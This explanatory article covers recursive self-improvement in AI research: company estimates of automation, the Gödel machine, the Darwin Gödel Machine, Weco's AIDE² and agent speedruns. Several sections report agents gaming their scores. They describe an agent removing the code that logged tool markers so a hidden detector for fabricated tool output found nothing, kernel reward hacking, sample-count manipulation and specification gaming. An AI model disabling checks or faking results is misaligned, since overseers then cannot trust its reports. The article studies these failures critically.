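# Recursive self-improvement as a research programme: attempts to automate AI research, their measured effect, and the startups built on the idea

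## What it means for AI to improve AI research

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves the means of making AI systems, and the resulting system then does the same. The idea is about sixty years old. More recently, AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research is done by their own models, and some name RSI as a goal. Readers of those figures have to judge both how much of AI research AI does today and what that implies.

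In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic measured AI's contribution to their research in different ways. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, estimated that in October its agents (AI models that use tools to work through a task over many steps) finished 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Both figures appear in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI counted successes only among tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so its figure excludes work that nobody would trust to an agent. Anthropic estimated a share of all its research and development work, weighted by how long each task would take a person, and relied partly on ratings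 that Claude produced. A company could therefore score high on OpenAI's measure and low on Anthropic's in the same month.

### Four things that share a name

Loose terminology makes matters worse. When OpenAI published a report on its own research in September 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) said of RSI, "I think it's their new AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an older goal that companies have announced but struggled to define. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers posted since 2024, found that researchers also use "self-improvement" for methods whose goals have almost nothing in common. The term covers at least four kinds of method that need to be distinguished.

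The most modest form of self-improvement is a model revising its own answer. It writes a draft, criticises it and writes another. Its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, don't change, so any gain disappears when the session ends. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that, without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Revision works much better when outside evidence, such as an error message from running code, shows where the draft went wrong.

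A model can also train on its own output. It produces many solutions to a set of problems, an automatic check removes the wrong ones, and training it on the rest changes its weights, so the gain lasts. The method depends on the check, so it works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can test an answer, and less well on essays or research plans. If the model also grades its own answers, it can learn to produce ones that score well without being better.

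Some agents rewrite their own code. A language model called once returns text and stops. To turn it into an agent, engineers put it in a loop with tools, so that it can run a program, read the output and try again. A research agent is a model set up this way to propose, run and interpret experiments over many steps. The code around the model, which controls its search, memory, tools and checks, is called the harness. Because the harness is stored in ordinary text files, an agent can edit it. In the basic form, no new model is trained, and the agent improves by making better use of the same one, for example by storing notes in a new way or running tests before handing in its work.

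In the last sense, which gives the subject its importance, an AI system designs and trains its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term RSI for a system that does this "fully autonomously". Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable. A closed loop is a development cycle that runs without human work, from choosing the goal to finishing the successor. No company has reported one for a frontier model, meaning a model at the leading edge of capability.

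The smaller kinds of self-improvement can serve as parts of this large one. A better harness makes a better research agent, and self-generated data can go into the next model's training. So a result about harnesses bears on whether AI can build its successor, but it is far from settling the question. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, only 139 of the 1,250 papers concern AI systems that do AI research. Nearly all the papers study what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed standard that it did not set, usually with a person checking the result. The count of 139 probably understates the most advanced work, because outsiders see only what the large companies choose to publish.

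### One cycle of development, in six phases

"AI research" covers many jobs, from choosing a problem to replacing a failed processor. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, lists more than sixty tasks and groups them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The list is modelled on O*NET, a database that economists use to break about a thousand American occupations into tasks. Epoch AI wrote its own list because O*NET's entry for computer scientists is too vague for the purpose, with tasks such as "analyze problems to develop solutions".

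A company that wants its next model to handle longer programming jobs first has to decide whether this is worth doing and what to give up for it. The scarce resource is often compute, the processing power used to train models, run them and conduct experiments, so each experiment displaces another. A typical decision at this stage is whether a training recipe that worked on a small model deserves a trial on a large one. Such choices call for research taste, which is judgement about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing.

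*Designing* means turning the aim into a research idea and an engineering specification. Here that might be a plan to train the model on programming exercises of increasing length, comparing three mixtures of exercises at small scale. *Building* means writing the experiment code and assembling the datasets, which here are the exercises and the automatic tests that check the solutions.

Epoch AI divides the *run* phase into monitoring training runs and fixing them when they go wrong, maintaining large hardware clusters, and keeping the service stable for users once a model is in production. Anthropic describes an example in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it had isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This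 took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

Next the researchers *analyse* the result, partly by scoring the new model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. In SWE-bench, a standard programming benchmark, the model receives a real open-source codebase and bug report, and it passes if its change fixes the bug and the project's own tests still succeed. Scores on it rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years, according to Anthropic. A score is most informative when it comes from a held-out test, whose data or tasks the system could not see while it was improving. If our imaginary company tuned its recipe on the same exercises it uses for the final score, a rise might show only that the model had got used to those exercises. Analysis also includes working out why a model did badly, which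 benchmark scores don't explain.

Finally, the team has to *communicate* by writing a memo on which mixture won, reporting the project's status and recording the decision. The memo informs the next choice of what to work on, and the cycle starts again. In practice, there are hundreds of small cycles inside the large one, and several phases go on at once.

Distinguishing the phases is useful because agents perform so unevenly across them that an average would hide the difference. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's figures, that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which belong to the run phase, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), which belong to the build phase.

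There is less to measure at the start of the cycle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used Epoch AI's phases to sort the text that the company's agents produced between January and August. Every kind of activity grew, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. That fraction may be weak evidence of who does the planning, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program and planning would look small in such a count whoever did it. The stronger evidence is OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains well behind them at choosing goals.

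Epoch AI proposed a scale from 0 to 5 for how much of a task AI does, separate from which phase the task is in. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the work while a person directs the work and reviews all of it, and at 3, it does large pieces under close direction. At 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. Anthropic's 26% figure is for work "led" by AI in much the same sense as level 4, so a person still supervises that share of the work.

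Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. More fundamentally, it notes that the list describes how people do AI research. AI systems with other ways of passing information to each other may never need to write a memo, and they might make progress in ways the list doesn't include. The share of listed tasks that have been automated could then stay below 100% long after the remaining tasks had stopped mattering.

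### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

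The first steps of Good's argument are hard to fault, but it gives little basis for predicting how fast machines would improve. If a machine is better than people at designing machines, some improvement follows, but the next one could be smaller or take longer. Good also started from a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything, which leaves open how to build one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist on the risks of advanced AI, argued that self-improvement could start from a less capable system. His "seed AI" needs only the ability to improve its own intelligence, by changing its architecture as well as learning new facts. In his view, the important threshold is competence at AI design, which a system might reach while still poor at much else. Today's programmes to automate AI research rest on a similar assumption, but they usually aim to improve a whole research process, including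 its staff, code and computers, rather than a single program that examines its own source code.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, gave self-improvement a mathematical form in 2003 with the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It is a program with two parts. One part does whatever task the machine has. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the machine's own code and its utility function, which is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The search is for a theorem of one specific kind:

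expected future reward if the machine switches to the new code now > expected future reward if it keeps the old code and goes on searching

When the machine finds a proof that rewriting itself now is better than continuing to search, it makes the rewrite. The value of continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine will not make a small improvement that prevents a larger one. The proof searcher is part of the code, so the machine can replace that too, once it has proved that the replacement is an improvement.

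Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, because it must prove that a change to itself will help before making it. Whether a new training recipe will help depends on the data, the hardware and how a huge network behaves after weeks of training. Engineers have no axioms from which to derive the answer, so they find out by trying. A Gödel machine would keep searching for a proof and change nothing. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also sets a theoretical limit. Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would have to pass over any useful change whose usefulness was one of those statements. In practice, it would get stuck long before this limit mattered. Modern agents that rewrite their own code test each change instead, and keep it if the score goes up. This makes self-improvement possible to build, but without the guarantee that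 a proof would give that each change helps.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of RSI tend to slide between three claims, and evidence for the weakest often ends up supporting the strongest.

One claim is that AI assists AI research. Testing it requires comparing the work people do with AI to the work they would have done without it. An example is OpenAI's statement that by September 2026 it had reached its goal of a "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. AI can help researchers a great deal without the process being recursive, just as compilers and faster chips have assisted AI research for decades.

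Another claim is that better AI assists AI research more. Testing it requires comparing generations of models on the same work. OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% does not meet that standard, because the mix of tasks changed between March and October and researchers may have learned what to delegate. A test that Anthropic repeats at every model release comes closer. Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about fifty-two-fold in April 2026. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as gains in real training speed, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. The test is a fair comparison between models, but only for one kind of task, with a goal set by someone else.

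The strongest claim is that the process sustains itself, so that each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner. For the gaps between models to keep shrinking, the help from each new model has to grow faster than the difficulty of making the next. Suppose a new generation of models takes twelve months without AI. If AI halves the work and its contribution then stays the same, a new generation arrives every six months as long as the work gets no harder, but the gap doesn't shrink any further. If each model helps more than the last while the remaining problems also get harder, the gap might fall from six months to five and then rise to seven. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely but says one could happen if chips or electricity run short, or if more compute and data turn out not to produce good research judgement.

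## How a self-improving research agent is built and checked

Researchers automated the process of testing changes and keeping the improvements years before anyone applied it to the program that runs the search. The process first produced better neural networks, then better algorithms, and only recently better research agents. The strength of such a result as evidence depends on details that headlines rarely mention, such as who could see the test data and the budget for each attempt.

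### Searching for better networks and programs

Ten years ago, specialists mostly designed neural networks by hand, choosing the number of layers, the size of the filters in each and the connections between them. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a second network, the controller, to make these choices and output them as a sequence. The system built the network described, trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images left out of the training. It used that accuracy as a reward to train the controller to propose designs like the successful ones more often.

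After 12,800 designs, the best network had a test error of 3.65%. It was 0.09 percentage points more accurate than the previous best network of a similar type and ran 1.05 times as fast, though another human design in the same comparison reached an error of 3.46%. A second search, for a component of language models, beat the best earlier result by 3.6 points of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The work took 800 graphics processors two weeks, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field that followed. Later methods needed less computing because candidate networks shared weights. The controller got better at searching as it went along, but it produced image classifiers and language-model components, and an image classifier can't help design the next one.

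Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to search for computer programs. It suits problems where a good answer is hard to find but easy to score. A person writes the scoring program, called the evaluator, and usually a skeleton of the solution with one crucial function left open. The language model reads two earlier versions of that function, ranked by score, and writes a new one. The evaluator runs the new version and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer. Otherwise, the version goes into a database, from which the system draws the next pair. The database keeps several populations of programs separate and regularly restarts the weakest half of the populations from good programs in the others, so that the search doesn't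 settle too early on one approach.

The team tried this on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Another of its programs raised a lower bound on how fast such sets grow with the number of dimensions, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in that program's code, which helped them build larger constructions.

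All this took about a million samples from a language model that never changed and was often wrong. The errors did little harm because the evaluator caught them. Chen and colleagues see the same pattern across the literature on self-improvement, with the strongest gains where a formal verifier checks the results and the weakest where a model assesses itself.

AlphaEvolve, from the same laboratory, works on whole codebases instead of a single function. A fast Gemini model generates many proposals, a stronger model generates fewer but better ones, and automatic evaluators score them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several improvements to Google's own computing. The system found a scheduling rule for data centres that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. It also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made one routine in Gemini's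 architecture 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a routine used in many language models, by up to 32.5%, and removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips.

The reduction in Gemini's training time comes closest to recursion, since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models. But making one routine 23% faster cut total training time by only 1%, which implies that the routine took up about a twentieth of it. If every new generation of Gemini brought another saving of the same size, ten generations would cut training time by about 10%. Training a model faster also doesn't make it better at proposing programs.

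The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimising such a routine now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips. In two days, the system had found better rules for managing cached data, a task that had previously taken people months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are the developer's own comparisons with earlier projects, not with a team working on the same problem at the same time.

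### An agent that edits its own code

In each of these systems, people designed most of the search procedure, and the search worked on something else. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the search to the agent itself. The starting point was a coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The language models stayed frozen, but the agent could edit the Python code around them. The reasoning is that editing this code is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself.

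Each round begins with the choice of a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes this into a copy of its own code, which makes a new agent. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks and, if it can still edit code at all, fifty more; on SWE-bench, the most promising agents attempt 200 in total. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

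weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working offspring)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four. One that solves only a fifth of its tasks gets about 0.05, so the search still occasionally returns to it. This is useful because a change that lowers the score can lead to one that raises it. The best agent on SWE-bench had two such drops in score in its ancestry. When the team removed the archive and always edited the latest agent, the score reached only 23.0%.

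With the archive, 80 rounds raised the agent's score on 200 SWE-bench tasks from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents could view part of a file, replace a few words without overwriting the rest, and make several attempts at a task before a model picked the best. One SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, and it brought a deliberately crude agent to roughly the level of an open-source agent that people had built around the same Claude model, which scored 51.0% on the same tasks.

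The search chose agents by their scores on those 200 tasks, so the tasks were not a held-out test, and the model that proposed improvements could read the benchmark's private tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorised answers, but their transfer experiments are better evidence. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the starting agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0% with the same model.

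Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with the agent evolved on Polyglot gaining only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. That agent had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini answering the test tasks. When the team replaced o3-mini with either of two Claude models, the agent's advantage over the starting agent on Polyglot shrank to little more than one point. Although some of the improvements the search found were general, others probably made up for weaknesses specific to the model used.

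### How the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed its score

A loop that keeps whatever scores well will also keep changes that raise the score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, which is called reward hacking. The clearest case in the Darwin Gödel Machine began in long sessions, when the Claude model sometimes wrote out a test command and a successful result as ordinary text without running anything. Sakana AI, which developed the system with a laboratory at the University of British Columbia, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the fake log became part of the agent's context, and the agent carried on as though its code had passed.

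The team then asked the system to stop its agents from inventing tool output. They set the log to include a special marker each time the agent really used a tool, so a marker in the model's own text meant the model was only imitating tool use. Over 150 rounds, one line of agents scored 1.67 out of 2.0 by legitimate means, such as deleting invented tool output. Another reached 2.0 after just two modifications because it had removed the code that logged the markers, so the detector found nothing and the agent could go on inventing results.

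The instructions explicitly prohibited changing the markers. It is hard to say whether the model meant to cheat, since a comment in the altered code describes the edit as a switch to a "structured format". The loop selects on the score whatever the motive. Sakana AI caught the problem because the archive records every change. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent cheated more often when they didn't hide the checking functions from it, but in this case it disabled a check that was hidden.

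### AIDE², step by step

Weco AI, a company that develops research agents, built AIDE², a system with stricter scoring (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). It tests its agents on small AI research and development tasks, which measure skill at self-improvement more directly than the programming tasks used in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

In the inner loop, a research agent works on one task. It receives existing code and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of the model that the code trains. It repeatedly proposes a new version, runs it and reads the score. Each version branches off from an earlier one, so the versions form a tree. The starting agent is a simplified form of AIDE, an older agent from Weco. It can draft a new approach, debug a version that failed or improve one that works, and it always builds on the highest-scoring version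 so far. When its budget runs out, it submits one version of its choice.

Each task has a fixed budget in dollars, which covers the cost of both running the code and the text that the language model reads and writes. The limit prevents an agent from raising its score just by making more attempts, so it can improve only by using the same money more effectively.

Each task also has two scores. The agent sees the public score while it works. The private score comes from data that the agent never sees, and it applies to the version that the agent hands in. A solution that fits only the public data will therefore do badly. The grade of an agent *a* is the mean of its private scores:

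g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Here T is the number of tasks, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the private scores of the versions the agent submitted. The tasks come from three families: training models, writing heuristics for optimisation puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other AI systems. The system runs each task several times and averages the scores, because the same agent's results can vary widely between attempts.

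The outer loop does to the agent what the agent does to a piece of code. In words, the algorithm is:

1. Run the starting agent on all the tasks and compute its grade. It becomes the incumbent.
2. Show the outer agent the earlier agents and their grades, and have it rewrite part of the incumbent's code.
3. Run the rewritten agent on all the tasks, with the same budget for each task as before, and compute its grade.
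4. If the new grade is higher than the incumbent's, the rewritten agent becomes the incumbent. Otherwise, the old one stays.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the planned number of rounds, then return the incumbent.

The outer agent was the research agent that Weco's staff had built for production use, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The inner agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, because evaluating a rewrite costs far more than writing one.

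The rule in step 4 is simple but may be wasteful. When Zhang and colleagues had their system always edit the best agent so far, it reached 39.7% on SWE-bench instead of 50.0%. The private scores were useful, though, since about a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score.

### What eight days of rewriting produced

Weco's main run lasted eight days and tested 99 proposed rewrites. The loop accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent, which took two years to develop, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

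On average, an accepted rewrite added about 0.011 to the grade. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of roughly 0.004 to 0.007 as noise, so one or two of the seven accepted rewrites may have passed by chance. They point out that a single false acceptance can derail the rest of a run, because the loop makes all its later edits to the wrong agent.

Most of the changes concern how the agent allocates its budget. The starting agent kept refining its best version, so nearly all its attempts could derive from one draft. The final agent chooses among five strategies, ranging from conservative changes to aggressive rewrites. It favours strategies that have scored well, with a bonus for those it has tried less often. Every five steps, it also continues its best solution so far with a different strategy.

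At every step, the final agent sends the language model a short summary of the run instead of the full history it used to send. It adds recent error messages only if at least 15% of its attempts have failed. By the end of a run, its prompts were about one-seventh as long as the starting agent's on one benchmark and about one-fiftieth as long on two others. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can pay for more attempts.

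Several proposals had the agent combine multiple answers by majority vote. The loop rejected them all because its budget was fixed, and the extra model calls used money that could have paid for more search. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, had adopted multiple attempts with a judge, and its better agents cost more to run than the first one.

One change is harder to classify. In one task, the script that computed the private score failed completely if a single test case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair of a broken evaluation, which seems right. But it also means that the agent could affect its own evaluation, and some of the rise in the grade may come from the patch.

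A better test is whether the agents improved on tasks that had played no part in the run. Weco used four outside benchmarks, with these results (higher is better, and ± gives one standard error):

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: 10 programming-contest problems | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
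| MLE-Bench: 22 machine-learning competitions | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench: 18 machine-learning research tasks | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2: one weather-forecasting model | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, which is good evidence that the loop did more than fit the tasks used for selection. The final agent and the human-built agent are closer than Weco's phrase "matches or exceeds" might suggest. They are level on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench is about the size of the error. The final agent's clearest win is on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent did no better than the stripped-down agent the run started from. The weather result is notable because the selection tasks included neither weather forecasting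 nor physics. Both evolved agents found the same kind of numerical improvement on every attempt, while the human-built agent came close at most once, but this was one task with three attempts per agent. The rewrites accepted after step 47 made a clear difference only on ALE-Bench.

FML-Bench was also the only one of the four where the main limit was on steps instead of money. Cheap prompts help less under a step limit, which could explain why the final agent had no lead there. The choice of language model could also explain it, since Weco used a different one for each of several benchmarks.

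The final harness also helped other models, though unevenly. With a larger budget on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final harness, while Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1,796 in the starting harness. Part of the benefit at this budget came from avoiding crashes, since 48 runs of the starting agent stopped early when their prompts grew too long for the model. On MLE-Bench, the final harness made no measurable difference to Fable 5.

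Weco also tested for reward hacking, using a kind of task that wasn't in the main run. Agents had to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics processor, and saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. Weco then put the kernels into real training code. A case counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but crashed or lost over half of its speed-up in training. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85. The human-built agent's rate was 39%.

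The fall in hacking is encouraging because the grade did not reward honesty on these tasks. One plausible cause is a standing instruction the loop added, reminding the model that a private test will decide the score and that it should prefer robust solutions. Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which rewrites were responsible. The sample is also small, with 38 combinations of kernel and training code, and the final agent led the human-built one by about three cases. A third of the cases still counted as hacking at the end.

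### Whether a better agent is a better improver

The main run was recursive in a limited sense. Each accepted agent was the next to be edited, but the same human-built agent did all the editing. New agents weren't accepted any faster as the run went on, and nothing in the set-up would have sped this up. For self-improvement to speed up, the improved agent has to take over the editing and do it better than the agent it replaces.

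In Srikanth and colleagues' ignition test, two editors each tried to improve the agent from step 47, in three runs of 50 steps per editor. One editor was that same agent and the other was the human-built one. Final grades averaged 0.780 with the evolved editor and 0.782 with the human-built one. The evolved editor got near its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built editor, which would be an important difference if it held up. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because there were few runs and the results varied widely, and they say that enough further runs to settle it would be prohibitively expensive.

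All of these averages are close to the main run's final score of 0.778. Changes to the harness may not be able to raise Gemini 3 Flash's score much further on those tasks. If so, two editors of very different ability would reach the same score and differ only in how quickly they got there.

The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some evidence that improved agents are better at making further improvements. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system, in which evolved agents edited themselves, with a version in which the starting agent did all the editing. The full system reached 50.0% on SWE-bench, and the other version reached 39.0%. In the full system, 51.3% of the agents produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the other version. But the full system cost $22,000 to run and the other version about $10,000, so better editing may not account for the whole difference.

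In both projects the language models stayed fixed, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits what their system can achieve. They left having an agent rewrite its own training code to future work. Every task also came with a score to raise, whereas in open research, part of the work is deciding what to measure.

### A checklist for results of this kind

Weco designed its experiment around the first four of these questions, and the difficulties it ran into suggest the other two.

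1. Did the system improve repeatedly? A single successful rewrite may be luck, or may fix an obvious flaw in a crude starting agent. A convincing result has a series of accepted changes, each clearly larger than the difference between two runs of the same agent.

2. Did every version have the same budget? A limit in dollars is usually better than one in steps or hours, because it counts long prompts and extra attempts alike. The cost of the search matters as well. If finding a harness costs $22,000 and it saves a dollar each time someone uses it, it pays for itself after 22,000 uses.

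3. Do the gains hold on unseen tasks? A private score doesn't settle this if the search used it to choose between versions. Tasks from another field are a stronger test, and so is a check that a higher score leads to the practical result that people wanted.

4. How strong is the human baseline? It should be the best agent that people have built for the job, with the same model and budget. Weco's baseline scored higher than six other agents on FML-Bench, but by small margins compared to the noise, and Weco left out the agent that the benchmark's own creators had introduced.

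5. How many times did the whole search run? Testing the winning agent again and again shows how good that agent is, not whether the method would find another one like it. Three complete runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on 50 Polyglot tasks averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Weco also completed three runs, but its results on the outside benchmarks all come from the one with the most accepted rewrites.

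6. Has the improved agent been tried as the improver? The fair comparison gives the old and new agents the same code to improve, the same budget and enough runs to separate skill from luck. If the new agent doesn't win, the method may still be a cheap way to build better agents, but there is no reason yet to expect the next improvement to come sooner.

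## Whether agents can carry out open-ended research

The agents in AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine always had a score to raise, so much of a researcher's work had been done in advance. If the task is to make a program run faster, someone has already decided that speed matters, how to measure it and what counts as a valid answer. The agent can try bad ideas as well as good ones, because the timing shows which version to keep. In contrast, one question in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits, each controlled by changing the model's weights. Before running anything, a researcher has to decide what counts as a trait, how to measure it and what result would mean the answer is no, and a computer can't check any of those decisions.

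Failure is also harder to interpret without a score. If a change makes a program slower, the agent drops it. In open-ended research, a null result might mean that the idea is wrong, the dataset was too small, or the code had a bug. A good part of research taste is telling these causes apart and knowing when to start again.

Models may also get less training in open-ended research. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

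### Tests with a score to beat

In Anthropic's code-speed test, an agent has little to decide beyond how to rewrite the code. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In under a year, Claude's speed-up rose from about threefold to about 52-fold, or from slightly below the result of a day's skilled work to far above it. It is hard to say how far above, because the human estimate stops at fourfold and further gains get harder once the obvious inefficiencies are gone.

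The nanoGPT speedrun gives agents more choice. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy, and in the version used here the aim is to do it in as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, describes 153 attempts by 18 models. Each agent had eight H200 graphics processors and no internet access, and the longest runs lasted more than eight days. The agents knew that a better method existed but not what it was. They started from a recipe that takes 3,290 steps, and the human record is 2,600, so the share of the gap that an agent closed is:

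(3,290 − agent's steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

| Model | Steps after one day | Fewest steps | Share of gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
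| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

These are each model's best results rather than averages. Prime Intellect usually started a model at least three times and continued the most promising run after a day. Two runs of the same model could be about 54 steps apart at that point, so Fable 5's 35-step lead over Opus 5 after one day may be luck. Its final lead is much larger, but it also had three times as long and could use about 1,700 processor-hours. Prime Intellect found both models ahead of the rest when it compared models at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of text written.

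Almost every model found the same promising ideas but they differed in how they tested them, so the runs are unusually direct evidence on research taste. Weaker models gave up on an idea after a single run, or blamed it for a crash that their own code had caused. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice because of its own scaling bugs. The stronger models repeated borderline experiments with different random seeds and retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the recipe. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

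In 42 runs, agents worked out that the same recipe with the same seed gives slightly different results each time, because graphics processors are not perfectly deterministic. Prime Intellect had deliberately not told them this. The variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knows about it can compare two recipes on one seed and detect smaller differences for the same money. Working this out took experimental judgement, though a fixed score rewarded it.

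None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. People working on the same speedrun introduced one in October 2024, an optimiser called Muon that cut training time by 21%. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's weights at each step. Prime Intellect can't tell whether the lack of novelty comes from the set-up or from a limit of the models. Other results from similar tests are much lower. Prime Intellect cites a test by the company Intology in which agents with about 2.7 days on one eight-processor machine recovered less than a tenth of the progress people had made in five months.

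Speedruns are also open to cheating. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiments, some models manipulated the number of samples to pass the statistical test. The new rules therefore required eight training runs on seeds the agent couldn't control, with an average result good enough that it would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries. Another model checked every run hourly and found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

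Results were less reassuring in a smaller speedrun, where three models had five attempts each to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible on one graphics processor. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not beat the existing record of 1.98 seconds. Fable 5 did, but it also gamed the specification, so someone has to read its code before trusting its time.

### Post-training a model and supervising a stronger one

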